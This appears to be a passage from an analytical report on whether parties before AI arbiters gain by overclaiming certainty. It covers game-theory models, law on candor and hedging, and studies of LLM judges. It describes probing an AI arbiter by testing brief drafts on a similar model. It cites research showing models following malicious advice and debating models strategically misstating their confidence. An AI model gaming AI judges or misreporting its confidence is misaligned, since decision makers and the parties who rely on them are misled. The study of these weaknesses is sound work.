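
Whether Alder gains by exaggerating depends on which column of the table describes an AI arbiter. The experiments on AI judges in which hedged answers lost don't settle this, because the answers didn't come from parties with money at stake. A model might treat "probably" differently in a claimant's brief than in a quiz answer.

Kartik and colleagues' definition of credulity covers more than simple trust. It includes a partially naive receiver, who knows that senders may mislead it and discounts their claims, but by its own rule rather than according to what senders actually do. A language model fits this description in one respect, because its reading of "certain" comes from its training and instructions. If every party began to overclaim next year, the model would keep applying the same discount until someone retrained it or changed the prompt.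 A human arbitrator who noticed that all the parties were expressing more certainty in their briefs could adjust from one case to the next.

Parties can also learn how much an AI arbiter discounts confident claims. A law firm can try ten drafts of a brief on a commercial model that resembles the arbiter, or on the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator. It could not try them on a human arbitrator who was going to hear the case. With enough drafts, a party could find out roughly how sure it should sound.

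Some evidence suggests that models underestimate selfish motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed less self-interest and more benevolence to a whistleblower than people did. The lower self-interest scores matched a weaker signal inside the models, so they were not merely polite answers. But a whistleblower is a sympathetic figure, and a model might more easily recognize self-interest in a claimant asking for $50,000.

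A model may also recognize bad advice and follow it anyway. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models tasks such as choosing a safe software patch or avoiding a fraudulent listing. The models succeeded 67% to 74% of the time on their own, but success fell by an average of about 41 percentage points when another model gave them malicious advice. Yet when asked to estimate how useful the advised action would be, the models generally rated harmful actions below zero and helpful ones above it. The study used only 24 tasks and described the adviser simply as an outside source of suggestions, whereas an arbiter hears from two parties whose interests plainly conflict and who each have reason to attack the other's claims.

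The same gap between easy and realistic settings appears in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to Robinson and colleagues' summary, models may account for a speaker's incentives very well in controlled tests but less well with material such as online advertisements, which are closer to a brief than the controlled tests are.

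The best evidence against credulity in models comes from *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), in which one model with something to gain described an insurance claim, a job applicant or a used car, and another estimated the truth. The receiver had access to the sender's objectives and could check a few of its statements. Receivers' disbelief in what senders told them ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 on a weighted scale from 0 to 1. Some of this disbelief was misplaced, since disbelief in true statements ranged from 0.05 to 0.22.

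When Mahmud and colleagues reran the game between one sender and one receiver with all checks disabled and no cost for making claims, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's estimates were the least accurate. The estimates were most accurate when the receiver could see whether everything the sender disclosed was true, although the sender then left out unfavorable facts instead. An AI arbiter can check the delivery date against the log, but it can't check what Alder's crew would otherwise have done.

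Operators can also tell an arbiter to take a party's motives into account. Robinson and colleagues report that making models aware of the adviser's intentions can help them recover their unaided performance. Mahmud and colleagues improved a receiver by adding guidance to its prompt, but the gain came mainly from fewer wasted checks, so their result is weaker evidence on whether instructions help a model see through exaggeration.

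A test of credulity needs to separate good judgment from general suspicion. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) offers a way to do this for models under pressure from users. The user pushes the model toward a wrong answer on some questions it has answered correctly, and toward the right answer on others it has answered wrongly. A model with good judgment changes its answer only in the second group, whereas a stubborn one keeps its answer in both. A test of an arbiter should likewise include unhedged claims that the evidence supports and others that it does not. If the arbiter discounts both equally, it has become harder to persuade but no better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones.

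Making the arbiter more suspicious of stated certainty in general would not necessarily change what Alder does, either. Suppose a new prompt halves the arbiter's response to stated certainty, so that b falls from 0.25 to 0.125. At k = $31,250, Alder's best statement drops from 80% to 70%. At k = $6,250, Alder still claims full certainty, and would until b fell below 0.1, which corresponds to an assertion advantage of 4 points.

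On this evidence, an AI arbiter is most likely partly naive. It probably discounts advocacy somewhat, but not enough to correct fully for motive. It probably does better where it can check claims, but doesn't adjust when parties change how they write. This is a guess, because none of the experiments used a working AI arbiter. But parties have to guess too, and Kartik and colleagues point out that their results can hold even if the receiver isn't naive, as long as the sender thinks it might be. If Alder's lawyers believe that AI arbiters reward firm claims, they have a reason to remove the hedges whether or not that belief is correct.

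## Why rival parties push each other toward claims of certainty

Birch can make the same calculation as Alder. If both drop their hedges, the arbiter can no longer favor one side for its tone, so each side's chance of winning returns to 50%, but each still bears the expected cost of overclaiming.

### The choice facing Alder and Birch

Suppose this cost is $1,000, and each party either hedges or claims full certainty. The table shows each party's expected share of the $50,000 after the cost. Birch wins if it keeps the money.

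| | Birch hedges | Birch overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Alder hedges | $25,000 each | Alder $20,000, Birch $29,000 |
| Alder overclaims | Alder $29,000, Birch $20,000 | $24,000 each |

Alder gets $4,000 more by overclaiming, whether Birch hedges ($29,000 instead of $25,000) or overclaims ($24,000 instead of $20,000). Birch faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both overclaim and get $24,000 each, although they could have had $25,000 each by hedging.

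The gain is the same in both columns because the evidence is evenly balanced and one side's win is the other's loss. When one party makes a flat claim and the other hedges, the first gains exactly as much as the second loses. This is true of any arbiter that treats claimants and respondents alike, so the result doesn't depend on a further assumption about how the arbiter reads two flat submissions.

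Overclaiming remains the better choice as long as its expected cost is below $5,000, the value of the 10-point advantage. If the expected cost were $1,000, an assertion advantage of just over 2 points would be enough to make overclaiming worthwhile. An operator would struggle to rule out an advantage that small, since the matched-file test would need roughly 3,900 pairs if 20% of them changed outcome. The parties couldn't detect it either, so what they write would depend more on what their lawyers believe about AI arbiters than on what the arbiter does.

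The parties' losses also depend on who receives the penalty for overclaiming. If it goes toward the other side's costs, two overclaiming parties each expect to pay $1,000 and receive $1,000. Both are back at $25,000, so they lose nothing when both overclaim. Overclaiming is still the better choice for each party, so the arbiter still reads two flat submissions.

Alder and Birch can also overclaim partially. If the chance of winning depends on the difference between their stated certainties, and the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration, as before, each party's best statement is the same as when its rival hedged, because the rival's statement drops out of the calculation. But when both overclaim equally, their gains cancel and only the costs remain. If a claim of full certainty costs $1,000 on average, both claim full certainty and each ends up $1,000 worse off than if both had stated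 their true 60%. At $2,500 they still claim full certainty and lose $2,500 each. At $5,000 they both state 80% and lose $1,250 each, and at $20,000 they both state 65% and lose about $310 each. A moderate penalty can therefore leave the parties worse off than a light one, because they still overclaim and pay more for it.

Overclaiming pays whatever the rival does, so a party that cares only about money would do it without being pushed. But the rival's choice does change the reason for exaggerating. If Birch hedges, Alder would exaggerate to gain an extra $5,000, whereas if Birch has already overclaimed, Alder would do it to recover $5,000 that it has lost. Managers who would refuse to exaggerate for a gain may well agree to do it to recover a loss.

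### How claims rise from one submission to the next

The rivals push each other harder if the arbiter favors whichever party sounds even slightly surer. GPT-4o-mini may judge close cases this way, since it nearly always chose the unhedged answer when both were correct. However, Datta and Baitalik compared only hedged answers with unhedged ones and did not test smaller differences.

Suppose the parties take turns, and the surer party gets the full 10 points. A claim of full certainty costs an expected $4,000, and smaller exaggerations cost less according to the squared formula.

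| | Alder states | Birch states | Alder expects | Birch expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Alder raises | 70% | 60% | $29,750 | $20,000 |
| Birch raises | 70% | 80% | $19,750 | $29,000 |
| Alder raises | 90% | 80% | $27,750 | $19,000 |
| Birch raises | 90% | 100% | $17,750 | $26,000 |
| Alder matches | 100% | 100% | $21,000 | $21,000 |

Each move leaves the party that makes it better off at the time. Even at the end, Alder does better by matching Birch than by going back to 60%, which would bring it $20,000. But both finish $4,000 worse off than they started. With the same penalties, an arbiter that responded in proportion to the difference would have produced a milder result, with both parties at 85% and each about $1,560 worse off.

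A party that anticipates this escalation will claim full certainty in its first submission, so no escalation will be visible. Claims rise visibly only when parties react to what they have just read or learn from one case to the next. The American Arbitration Association's procedure gives parties some room to react within a case, because they file in turn and the claimant gets a reply. If Alder writes "probably" in its statement and drops the word in its reply without citing any new exhibit, the file contains evidence of the exaggeration. An arbitrator might well notice this, but none of the experiments on AI judges has tested whether a model would.

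Rival parties may stop short of claiming complete certainty. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested marked down words like "undoubtedly", so parties arguing before them would stop at plain statements. They could stop at even less confident claims if the arbiter resembled the more reflective people in Palmeira and Heath's study, who tended to distrust high confidence.

### Why competition might limit distortion

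Economists have long argued that rivalry between parties helps whoever has to decide between them. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) recounts a 1986 argument by Milgrom and Roberts that a decision maker can rely on interested parties and still always choose correctly, provided that the parties are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting to attempt it. If Alder leaves the size of its crew out of its statement, Birch has every reason to mention it. Shin, who compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in 1998, conjectured that the superiority of adversarial procedures depends heavily on the assumption that claims are fully verifiable. That assumption holds for the delivery log but not for Alder's account of what its crew would otherwise have done.

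Emons and Fluet drop the assumption in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* and still find that competition helps. Their arbiter must choose a number, such as the damages one party owes the other. Both parties know the true number, and each can misstate it at a cost equal to half the square of the misstatement. The arbiter can hear one party or both.

A party heard alone overstates the number by 1, and the arbiter, who understands its motives, subtracts 1 to get the true figure. If both parties testify at the same time, each distorts by only 0.5, in opposite directions, and the arbiter takes the average. Suppose the true delay is six days. Alder alone would claim seven. If Birch also testified, Alder would claim six and a half, Birch would claim five and a half, and the arbiter would settle on six. Each party distorts less because the arbiter gives its report only half the weight, so an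 extra day of exaggeration moves the result by only half a day. The cost of distortion rises with its square, so the total cost also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, even though two parties now distort.

The prediction is that Alder and Birch each exaggerate less because the other is there, but neither stops. Averaging their claims gives the right answer only when they distort equally. Certainty has an upper limit, unlike Emons and Fluet's numbers, so some of the pooling at full certainty that occurs with one party would remain with two.

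Emons and Fluet also consider parties that testify in turn. In one equilibrium both tell the truth, because the prospect of retaliation prevents the escalation shown in the table above. If Alder exaggerated, Birch would respond by understating, and the arbiter would treat Alder as the one that had deviated and work out the true number from Birch's report. Alder would bear the cost of exaggerating and gain nothing. But the equilibrium in which both parties distort by 0.5 also remains, and Emons and Fluet acknowledge that it is unclear why parties would settle on the truthful one. The threat also depends on the respondent speaking last, while the American Arbitration Association's rules give the claimant the final word.

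### Why distortion might persist

Vaccari keeps much of this setup, including parties who know the truth and an arbiter who understands their motives, but the arbiter can decide only whether the claimant wins or loses, as in the Alder and Birch example.

The model has equilibria in which the arbiter always decides correctly. In one of them, a claimant with a good but fairly close case overstates it so much that no claimant with a bad case would gain by imitating it, while the respondent tells the truth. But the claimant could avoid the cost of overstating by telling the truth too. The equilibrium therefore holds only if the arbiter would believe the case was bad, and rule against the claimant, even when both sides had truthfully described it as good. Vaccari rejects equilibria that rest on beliefs like this, and shows that no equilibrium in which the arbiter always decides correctly passes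 a standard test of whether the arbiter's beliefs are reasonable.

The remaining equilibrium results from a cycle of outbidding. Suppose the claimant deserves to win and tells the truth. The respondent can then make a false report just strong enough to change the decision. The claimant anticipates this and overstates its own case to offset the false report, so the respondent has to exaggerate further, and both spend more at each step. Eventually the respondent would have to spend more than a win is worth, so it returns to telling the truth. The claimant then no longer needs to exaggerate either, and the cycle begins again. Since no fixed pair of reports is stable, each party unpredictably tells the truth at some times and exaggerates at others. If the two sides are otherwise alike, the arbiter sides with the party whose report is more extreme.

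Vaccari's formulas show how much damage this can do. The following example measures the strength of a case on a scale that is positive when the claimant deserves to win and negative when the respondent does. It assumes that exaggerating by one full unit costs as much as a win is worth, and that smaller exaggerations cost proportionately less. If the true strength is one quarter, the formulas imply that each party reports it truthfully half the time and that the arbiter decides wrongly 37.5% of the time. With $50,000 at stake, a claimant that deserves all of it ends up with $25,000 on average, having lost $18,750 to wrong decisions and $6,250 to its own exaggerations.

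If the strength is above one half or below minus one half, both parties tell the truth, because persuading the arbiter otherwise is too great a burden. Halving the burden of exaggeration doubles the width of the range between those values, where they don't. Overclaiming in a brief is probably only a small burden, which suggests that the range could cover a large share of disputes.

Rivalry may also change the size of the exaggerations. A single party whose loss from exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration often does best with a partial overclaim. In Vaccari's model, rivals who face the same kind of loss are more likely to tell large lies than small ones when they lie. A party will exaggerate slightly more only if its chance of winning rises enough to offset the extra loss. That chance rises when its report beats more of the reports its rival might make, so in equilibrium the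 rival must make large misstatements more often than small ones.

More parties help only if they do not cooperate. With three or more informed parties, there is an equilibrium in which all tell the truth, because the arbiter can identify a lone liar by comparing its report with the others. Vaccari shows that parties with shared interests can break this equilibrium by agreeing to lie together. In a construction case, a subcontractor and its supplier might do this.

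Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, reach a related result without any fabrication. In their model, everyone already has the evidence. Each party proposes an interpretation of it, and the court picks the one that seems to fit better. If the court could always identify the better fit, both parties would have to offer the best interpretation, since a party that offered any other would lose. If the court sometimes errs, both have a reason to offer an interpretation that fits less well but would bring them more, because it might still win.

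The worked example places two pieces of evidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1 represents $50,000, the evidence points to awards of $10,000 and $25,000, and the best interpretation of it is about $17,450. The plaintiff argues for about $25,350 and the defendant for about $12,650. The court sides with the plaintiff 43% of the time, so the average award is about $18,100. This is a bias of only about $650 in favor of the plaintiff, who has the weaker evidence and takes the more extreme position. The parties would notice the uncertainty far more than the bias, because the court awards one party's figure or the other's, and the two figures are $12,700 apart.

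This example offers only limited support for a race toward claims of certainty. The weaker party takes the more extreme position but argues that the evidence is not very informative, which makes its own interpretation harder to reject. Froeb and colleagues call this an "obfuscation strategy". The stronger party argues that the evidence is informative. In a brief, the weaker side would ask for more money while insisting that the site records prove little either way. It would be exaggerating its position, but doing nearly the opposite of overclaiming certainty about what the records show.

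### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from what they assume about the arbiter. Emons and Fluet's arbiter can award any amount, knows how much each party will distort, and reads the reports without error. Vaccari takes away only the ability to award something in between, and wrong decisions return. Froeb and colleagues' court makes random errors in judging how well each interpretation fits and chooses between the parties' interpretations instead of forming its own. They find the same bias if the court takes a weighted average of the two positions, so letting an arbiter split the difference doesn't solve the problem if it also misjudges the evidence. (Choosing between two submitted figures is also how final-offer arbitration works.)

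An AI arbiter in a delay claim has to decide whether the late drawings caused the delay and how many days were lost. The first question is close to yes-or-no, and Vaccari's model suggests that exaggeration will do the most harm there. The second is a matter of degree, so if the arbiter can find seven days when Alder claims nine and Birch concedes five, the parties' distortions can partly cancel.

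AI arbiters probably do not meet the other two assumptions. In Suttle and Lillis's experiments, reversing the order of the parties changed some of the results, which is an error unrelated to the merits. And an arbiter that is only partly naive lacks an accurate estimate of how much the parties distort.

In the model by Froeb and colleagues, both parties move toward the best interpretation as the court's errors shrink, and the court's average award approaches it faster than they do. More evidence has the same effect. This gives some reason to hope that better AI arbiters would restrain exaggeration without being designed to, but the model assumes that the court's errors are random. An assertion advantage is a consistent error. Making an arbiter more consistent would not necessarily remove it, because the arbiter could give the same answer every time, whatever the order of the parties, and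 still favor the more flatly worded brief.

The parties in Emons and Fluet's model and in Vaccari's also know the true state of affairs, while Alder and Birch are each 60% sure of opposite things. Some of the difference between their briefs therefore reflects sincere disagreement, and an arbiter that treated all of it as strategy would overcorrect.

### People who compete to sell advice

In experiments on advice, people became surer when they had rivals. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran studies in which advisers tried to sell their judgments to customers. In one study the advisers competed with each other, and in another each was paired with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both studies, but more so when they competed, and overconfidence helped them sell. In a third study, competition still drove overconfidence when some advisers were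 better than others.

A 2009 New Scientist report on what appears to be the same research, reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes one experiment. Volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, they could see each adviser's confidence but not the weights the adviser had picked. The behavioral economist Dan Ariely explains that advisers divided 100% among weight ranges, and that buyers saw only how the percentages were spread. An adviser who put all 100% on one range looked surest.

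The most confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, so advisers made their estimates increasingly precise over the rounds. According to Ariely, the estimates did not become more accurate. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

According to the New Scientist report, the escalation disappeared when buyers faced a single adviser and only had to decide whether to buy. Datta and Baitalik found a similar difference between comparative and pointwise judging. People and language models may have different reasons for this, but in both cases confidence counted for more when the judge had to choose between rivals. An arbiter always has rival parties before it, but the procedure determines whether it has to compare their submissions directly.

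The experiment is a rough guide to arbitration because it differs from it in two ways, with opposite effects on how much confidence matters. The buyers saw neither the evidence nor the advice, only how sure each adviser was, so confidence probably influenced them more than it would influence an arbiter with a file of exhibits. But the buyers also met the same four advisers for eight rounds and could learn who had been wrong. An AI arbiter that starts every case afresh has no such record of Alder, and the arbitration may never reveal whether Alder's claim was true.

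Rivalry could lead to extreme claims even if the parties were rewarded for accuracy. Lichtendahl and Winkler modeled forecasters who are rewarded for being more accurate than their competitors. In LeCompte's summary of their 2007 paper, such forecasters rationally state extreme probabilities to improve their relative performance. This is a theoretical result about forecasters, but disputes also reward relative performance, since Alder can win by being more convincing than Birch even if it is wrong about how many days it lost.

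### AI systems as advocates

Parties may use language models to write their submissions, so it matters whether models also become more confident when they argue against each other. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. In each debate, both models gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

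The two sides' chances should add up to 100%. The models' average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before they had seen any opposing argument, and it rose to 83.3% by the end. Two bets of that size add up to about 167%, compared with 120% for Alder and Birch. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75% or higher. College debaters in an older study that Prasad and Nguyen cite were similarly overconfident on average, at 65%, but their confidence varied much more from person to person.

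The rise in the models' confidence during a debate is more informative than its level, because reading an opponent's case should sometimes make a model less confident. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that the opponent was equally capable, their average bet still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were told outright that their chance of winning was 50%, their average bet rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

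These figures do not measure overclaiming, because they record only how likely each model privately said it was to win, and its speeches could have sounded more or less certain than that. If the bets reflect what a model would tell its user, the problem is closer to sincere overconfidence. The bets are also about winning the debate, and a party can expect its argument to win without believing its claim is true. To measure overclaiming, Prasad and Nguyen would have had to ask each model how likely its side of the motion was to be right, then compare the answer with how sure its speech sounded to a reader.

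One version of the experiment came a little closer by showing each side's bets to the other. This gave the models a chance to bluff, but making the bets public hardly changed their averages, which were 63.5% at the start and 74.2% at the end. Prasad and Nguyen also compared the bets with the models' written private reasoning, which contained an explicit estimate less than half the time. Where it did, the bet didn't match the estimate in 20.4% of cases when bets were public and 17.6% when they were private. They suggest that some models adjusted their bets strategically, and quote cases in which a model acknowledged doing so. The difference in rates is small, however, and any bluffing was aimed at the opponent, whereas a party writing to an arbiter wants to impress the judge.

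The study cannot show whether confidence helped a model win. The AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The study also used models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may assess their chances better.

Suttle and Lillis's advocates wrote to persuade a judge, but had instructions to stay honest. It is still unknown whether a model trained or instructed to win before an AI arbiter would learn to overclaim.

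An AI drafting tool could lead Alder to overstate its case even if no one there intends to exaggerate. Suppose Alder's managers ask a model how strong their case is after Birch files its answer. If the model behaves like those in the debates, it will tend to give better odds than before, and the managers may sincerely believe it and write a firmer reply. The same may be happening at Birch, with the same model. Telling the model to think through why it would win and also why its opponent could seems to help. When Prasad and Nguyen did this, confidence rose by only about 3 points over the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most other versions. The models were still overconfident at the start, so the instruction did more to limit further increases in confidence than to correct the initial overconfidence.

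## What honest and legally advised parties lose by qualifying their claims

In the calculations so far, Alder and Birch could choose how sure to sound, but many parties have less freedom. A rule may require them to state a doubt, their lawyers may advise it, or their managers may be unwilling to write more than they believe. Others hedge out of habit, even when they have no doubt. If the arbiter has an assertion advantage, all of them are at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't hedge. The rules require fewer hedges than one might expect, so much of the disadvantage falls on parties that are more careful than the law requires.

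### What lawyers may assert

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adopt with changes, sets out a lawyer's duty of candor. Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal, or offering evidence that the lawyer knows to be false. According to the ABA's *II. Candor in Context* (2016), the model rule covered only false statements of "material" fact or law until 2002. Dropping that word extended the rule to more facts but did not limit how certain a lawyer may sound.

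Suppose Alder's lawyer, like her client, thinks it 60% likely that the late drawings caused the delay. She can write that they did, because she doesn't know that to be false. She could write the same thing if she thought it much less likely. Under the comments to the rule, a lawyer does not have to vouch for the evidence, and a brief ordinarily presents the client's assertions rather than the lawyer's own. She may even submit evidence that she reasonably believes is false, as long as she doesn't know it is and doesn't ignore an obvious falsehood. Rule 3.1, which forbids frivolous claims, requires lawyers to learn the facts and the law and to have a good-faith argument, but a comment published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes allows them to bring a case that they expect to lose.

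Some of the comments on Rule 3.3 push lawyers toward firmer claims. An advocate must present the client's case "with persuasive force", and the opponent ordinarily presents the other side. A lawyer must volunteer all the material facts she knows, including unfavorable ones, only when the opponent is absent, as in an application for a temporary restraining order. Alder's lawyer can therefore leave it to Birch to raise the size of the crew.

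Two passages in the comments could still restrain her. If she asserts something on her own knowledge, for instance in an affidavit about the site records, she has to know that it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. It is unclear from the comments whether 60% amounts to belief. Under the other passage, failing to disclose something can, in some circumstances, be equivalent to a false statement. If Alder's scheduling consultant called the drawings the "probable" cause and the lawyer wrote that the consultant had "confirmed" it, she would be misdescribing a document, which is much more serious than leaving "probably" out of an argument.

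### Court papers, statements of truth and experts

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11(b), a lawyer or unrepresented party who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have evidentiary support. Alder has a delivery log and site records, so it could state flatly that the drawings caused the delay. The rule requires a qualification only where support is still missing. If Alder suspects that Birch held the finished drawings for a week before sending them, but has no document to show it, Alder must specifically identify the allegation as one that will likely have support after further investigation. Lawyers often mark such allegations "on information and belief". In a procedure decided on written submissions alone, the claim may still carry that label when the arbiter reads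 it.

Denials get similar treatment. According to committee minutes published by U.S. Courts, the drafters of Rule 11 agreed that a party should be able to make its opponent prove a claim, as long as the party doesn't know the claim to be true. They voted 7–2 for a paragraph requiring a party either to have evidence for a denial or to identify it as resting on a lack of information or belief. *Rule 8*, as published by Justia, requires a party that knows too little to form a belief about an allegation to say so, and gives that statement the effect of a denial. A federal court therefore treats "we don't know" and "that is untrue" alike at the pleading stage, but an AI arbiter may not.

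In England and Wales, Part 22 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires a statement of truth on claims, defenses and witness statements. The signer declares that they believe the facts are true, and acknowledges that making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. This could put Alder's managers personally at risk, but a manager who sincerely thinks a claim more likely true than not would probably count as having an honest belief in it. A related practice direction does require a kind of hedge, because witnesses must indicate which statements come from their own knowledge and which from information or belief, and give the source of the information.

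Experts have the strictest duties. Under Part 35 of the same rules, an expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to the party that pays. If there is a range of opinion, the expert's report must summarize it and give reasons for the expert's own view. An expert who can't give an opinion without qualification must state the qualification. In the United States, the committee note to the 2023 amendment of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 advises forensic experts to avoid claims of "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective and so open to error. Estimating what Alder's crew would have done if the drawings had arrived on time also takes a lot of judgment. An expert who writes "six to nine days, depending on the weather" is giving the kind of opinion these rules call for, but could persuade the arbiter less than an opposing consultant who leaves out the doubts.

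### Which duties apply in private arbitration

Most of these rules apply only in court. The International Bar Association (IBA) Guidelines on Party Representation in International Arbitration (2013) cover arbitration, but they too forbid only knowingly false submissions of fact.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Must a 60% belief carry a hedge? | Does it apply in private arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
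| Model Rules 3.1 and 3.3 | Lawyers | No | Yes, if the arbitration is binding |
| Federal Rule 11(b) | Lawyers and unrepresented parties | Only if evidence is still missing | No, though it covers papers in a federal court case about the award |
| English statement of truth | Whoever signs | Probably not | Only if the parties or the arbitrator adopt it |
| English duties of experts | Experts | Yes, if the expert's opinion needs qualifying | Only if the parties or the arbitrator adopt them |
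| Note to Federal Rule 702 | Experts in US federal courts | It warns against claims of certainty | No |
| IBA Guidelines | Parties' representatives | No | Only if the parties agree or the arbitrators rely on them |

The lawyers' duty carries over because binding arbitration takes place before a tribunal, according to a comment in the rules published by Kansas Courts. In the American Arbitration Association's AI service, a human arbitrator issues the award, so a lawyer's submission still goes to a tribunal in the ordinary sense. If a future service had no human arbitrator, someone would have to decide whether software counts as a tribunal.

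The Model Rules do not bind a party that appears without a lawyer. The managers of a small contractor could write their own submission, though they would still have to follow the American Arbitration Association's general requirement to behave honestly and the law of fraud. If Alder has a lawyer and Birch does not, only Alder's submission comes from someone who could face professional discipline for it.

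### Why lawyers advise hedges that no rule requires

A flat claim can be used against the party that made it in a later case. Suppose a labor agency supplied Alder's crew and sent too few workers. If Alder tells the arbiter that the late drawings caused the whole delay and then sues the agency, the agency can quote Alder's brief against it. US evidence law generally lets a party use an opponent's earlier statements, and a court may refuse to let a party contradict a position on which it has already won. If Alder says only that the late drawings were "probably the main cause," it can more easily blame the agency for part of the delay. Arbitration is usually private, which lowers the risk, but Birch has a copy of the brief, and the papers may become public if either side goes to court over the award.

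Such a hedge can be worth more than it costs. Dropping its hedges would gain Alder $5,000 on average in the dispute with Birch. But if the unhedged sentence also reduced the average value of its claim against the agency by $6,000, Alder would be better off keeping the hedge even if it cared only about money. In the earlier formula, this $6,000 would count toward the expected cost of overclaiming. A lawyer is more likely than the client to anticipate this loss.

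Under US federal law, perjury requires a person to swear to something material that they do not believe to be true. An honest mistake is therefore not perjury, but it can still lead to an accusation and legal fees. A manager who was away when the drawings arrived has good reason to swear only that the foreman told her the date. Sometimes the law requires qualified wording. A contractor that claims more than $100,000 from the US federal government must certify that its supporting data are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge and belief. Because this phrase is standard, an arbiter would be wrong to treat it as a sign of doubt.

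Lawyers also have their own interests. Alder's lawyer risks discipline if a statement turns out to be knowingly false, but Alder bears most of the loss if a hedge loses the case. The lawyer therefore has some reason to advise more hedging than is good for Alder. A client that doesn't know how the arbiter reacts to hedges has little basis for objecting.

### What hedging costs Alder

If Alder states its true 60% certainty and Birch claims full certainty, Alder's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, an average loss of $5,000. A subcontractor with twenty disputes like this one would expect to win eight instead of ten. Honest parties with fewer doubts lose less. If the chance of winning depends on the difference between the parties' stated certainties, as before, an honest party that is 90% sure loses only 2.5 percentage points against the same rival, or $1,250.

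A more suspicious arbiter could still put Alder at a disadvantage. Suppose the arbiter subtracts 20 points from every party's stated confidence to correct for inflation. If Birch is 60% confident and writes 80%, the arbiter arrives at the correct figure. But if Alder is also 60% confident and honestly writes 60%, the arbiter arrives at 40%.

| Birch states | A credulous arbiter reads Alder and Birch as | An arbiter that subtracts 20 points reads them as | Alder's chance with either arbiter | Alder's average loss |
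|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% and 60% | 40% and 40% | 50% | $0 |
| 80% | 60% and 80% | 40% and 60% | 45% | $2,500 |
| 100% | 60% and 100% | 40% and 80% | 40% | $5,000 |

Subtracting the same amount from both parties doesn't change the difference between them, so Alder loses as much as it would with the credulous arbiter.

The suspicious arbiter could even be worse for Alder. A 60% claim meets the civil standard of "more likely true than not" if the arbiter believes it, but not if the arbiter reads it as 40%. This hurts claimants more than respondents because claimants have the burden of proof. If both parties honestly write 60% and the arbiter reads each as 40%, neither account meets the standard and Alder loses. If the arbiter had only the parties' words to go on, Alder's chance of winning would fall from 50% to zero, a loss of $25,000. The exhibits would normally prevent such a large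 drop.

Alder could avoid the misreading by inflating its claim as the arbiter expects. If the penalty factor k is $31,250, writing 80% has an expected cost of $1,250, and the arbiter correctly reads Alder as 60% sure. Writing 60% carries no penalty, but if the arbiter also reads Birch as 60% sure, Alder loses $2,500, twice the expected cost of exaggerating.

The American Arbitration Association's AI service is voluntary, so a lawyer who expects a cautious client's qualified claims to do badly can advise against using it. The client then loses whatever time and money the service would have saved.

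No known study measures how much represented parties lose in AI-decided cases by qualifying their claims.

### People who hedge without having doubts

In 1973 the linguist Robin Lakoff argued that women learn to speak tentatively, with more hedges and polite forms than men use. William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins later studied North Carolina trial courts and found that some women spoke this way far more than others, and some men did too. They concluded that the style had more to do with social powerlessness than with sex, and called it "powerless language".

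In *“Women’s Language” in Supreme Court Oral Arguments*, Núñez, Williams and colleagues searched the transcripts of 6,063 US Supreme Court cases from 1955 to 2024 for hedges, polite forms, hesitations and intensifiers such as "clearly". Women used all four more often than men, at a combined rate 8.3% higher. Justices used them more than advocates of the same sex, which is hard to reconcile with O'Barr and Atkins's explanation. The search ignored meaning, so it counted "generally" as a hedge even when the word accurately described a legal doctrine. The study also did not test whether speaking style affected who won.

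In their opening statements, which they had probably rehearsed, advocates hesitated and used intensifiers about half as often as usual, but they hedged about as often as usual. Núñez and colleagues attach little meaning to this, because an opening often summarizes the law and needs words like "usually". Still, it is some reason to doubt that careful editing would remove the hedges from a written submission.

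*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* cites a similar difference in job interviews, where women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.32. It also cites research in which such differences persisted among speakers of equal confidence and expertise. A manager who hedges out of habit may be 90% sure that the drawings caused the delay and still write "I think". An arbiter that takes her words at face value will underestimate how sure she is.

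In those interviews, women hedged only about 9% more than men on average. If a party that hedges an ordinary amount loses 10 points against a rival that uses no hedges, and the penalty is proportional to the number of hedges, then a party that hedges 9% more would lose about 0.9 points more, or $450 in Alder's case. But an arbiter that favored whichever party sounded even slightly surer could deduct the full 10 points for the same small difference. Some people also hedge far more than most.

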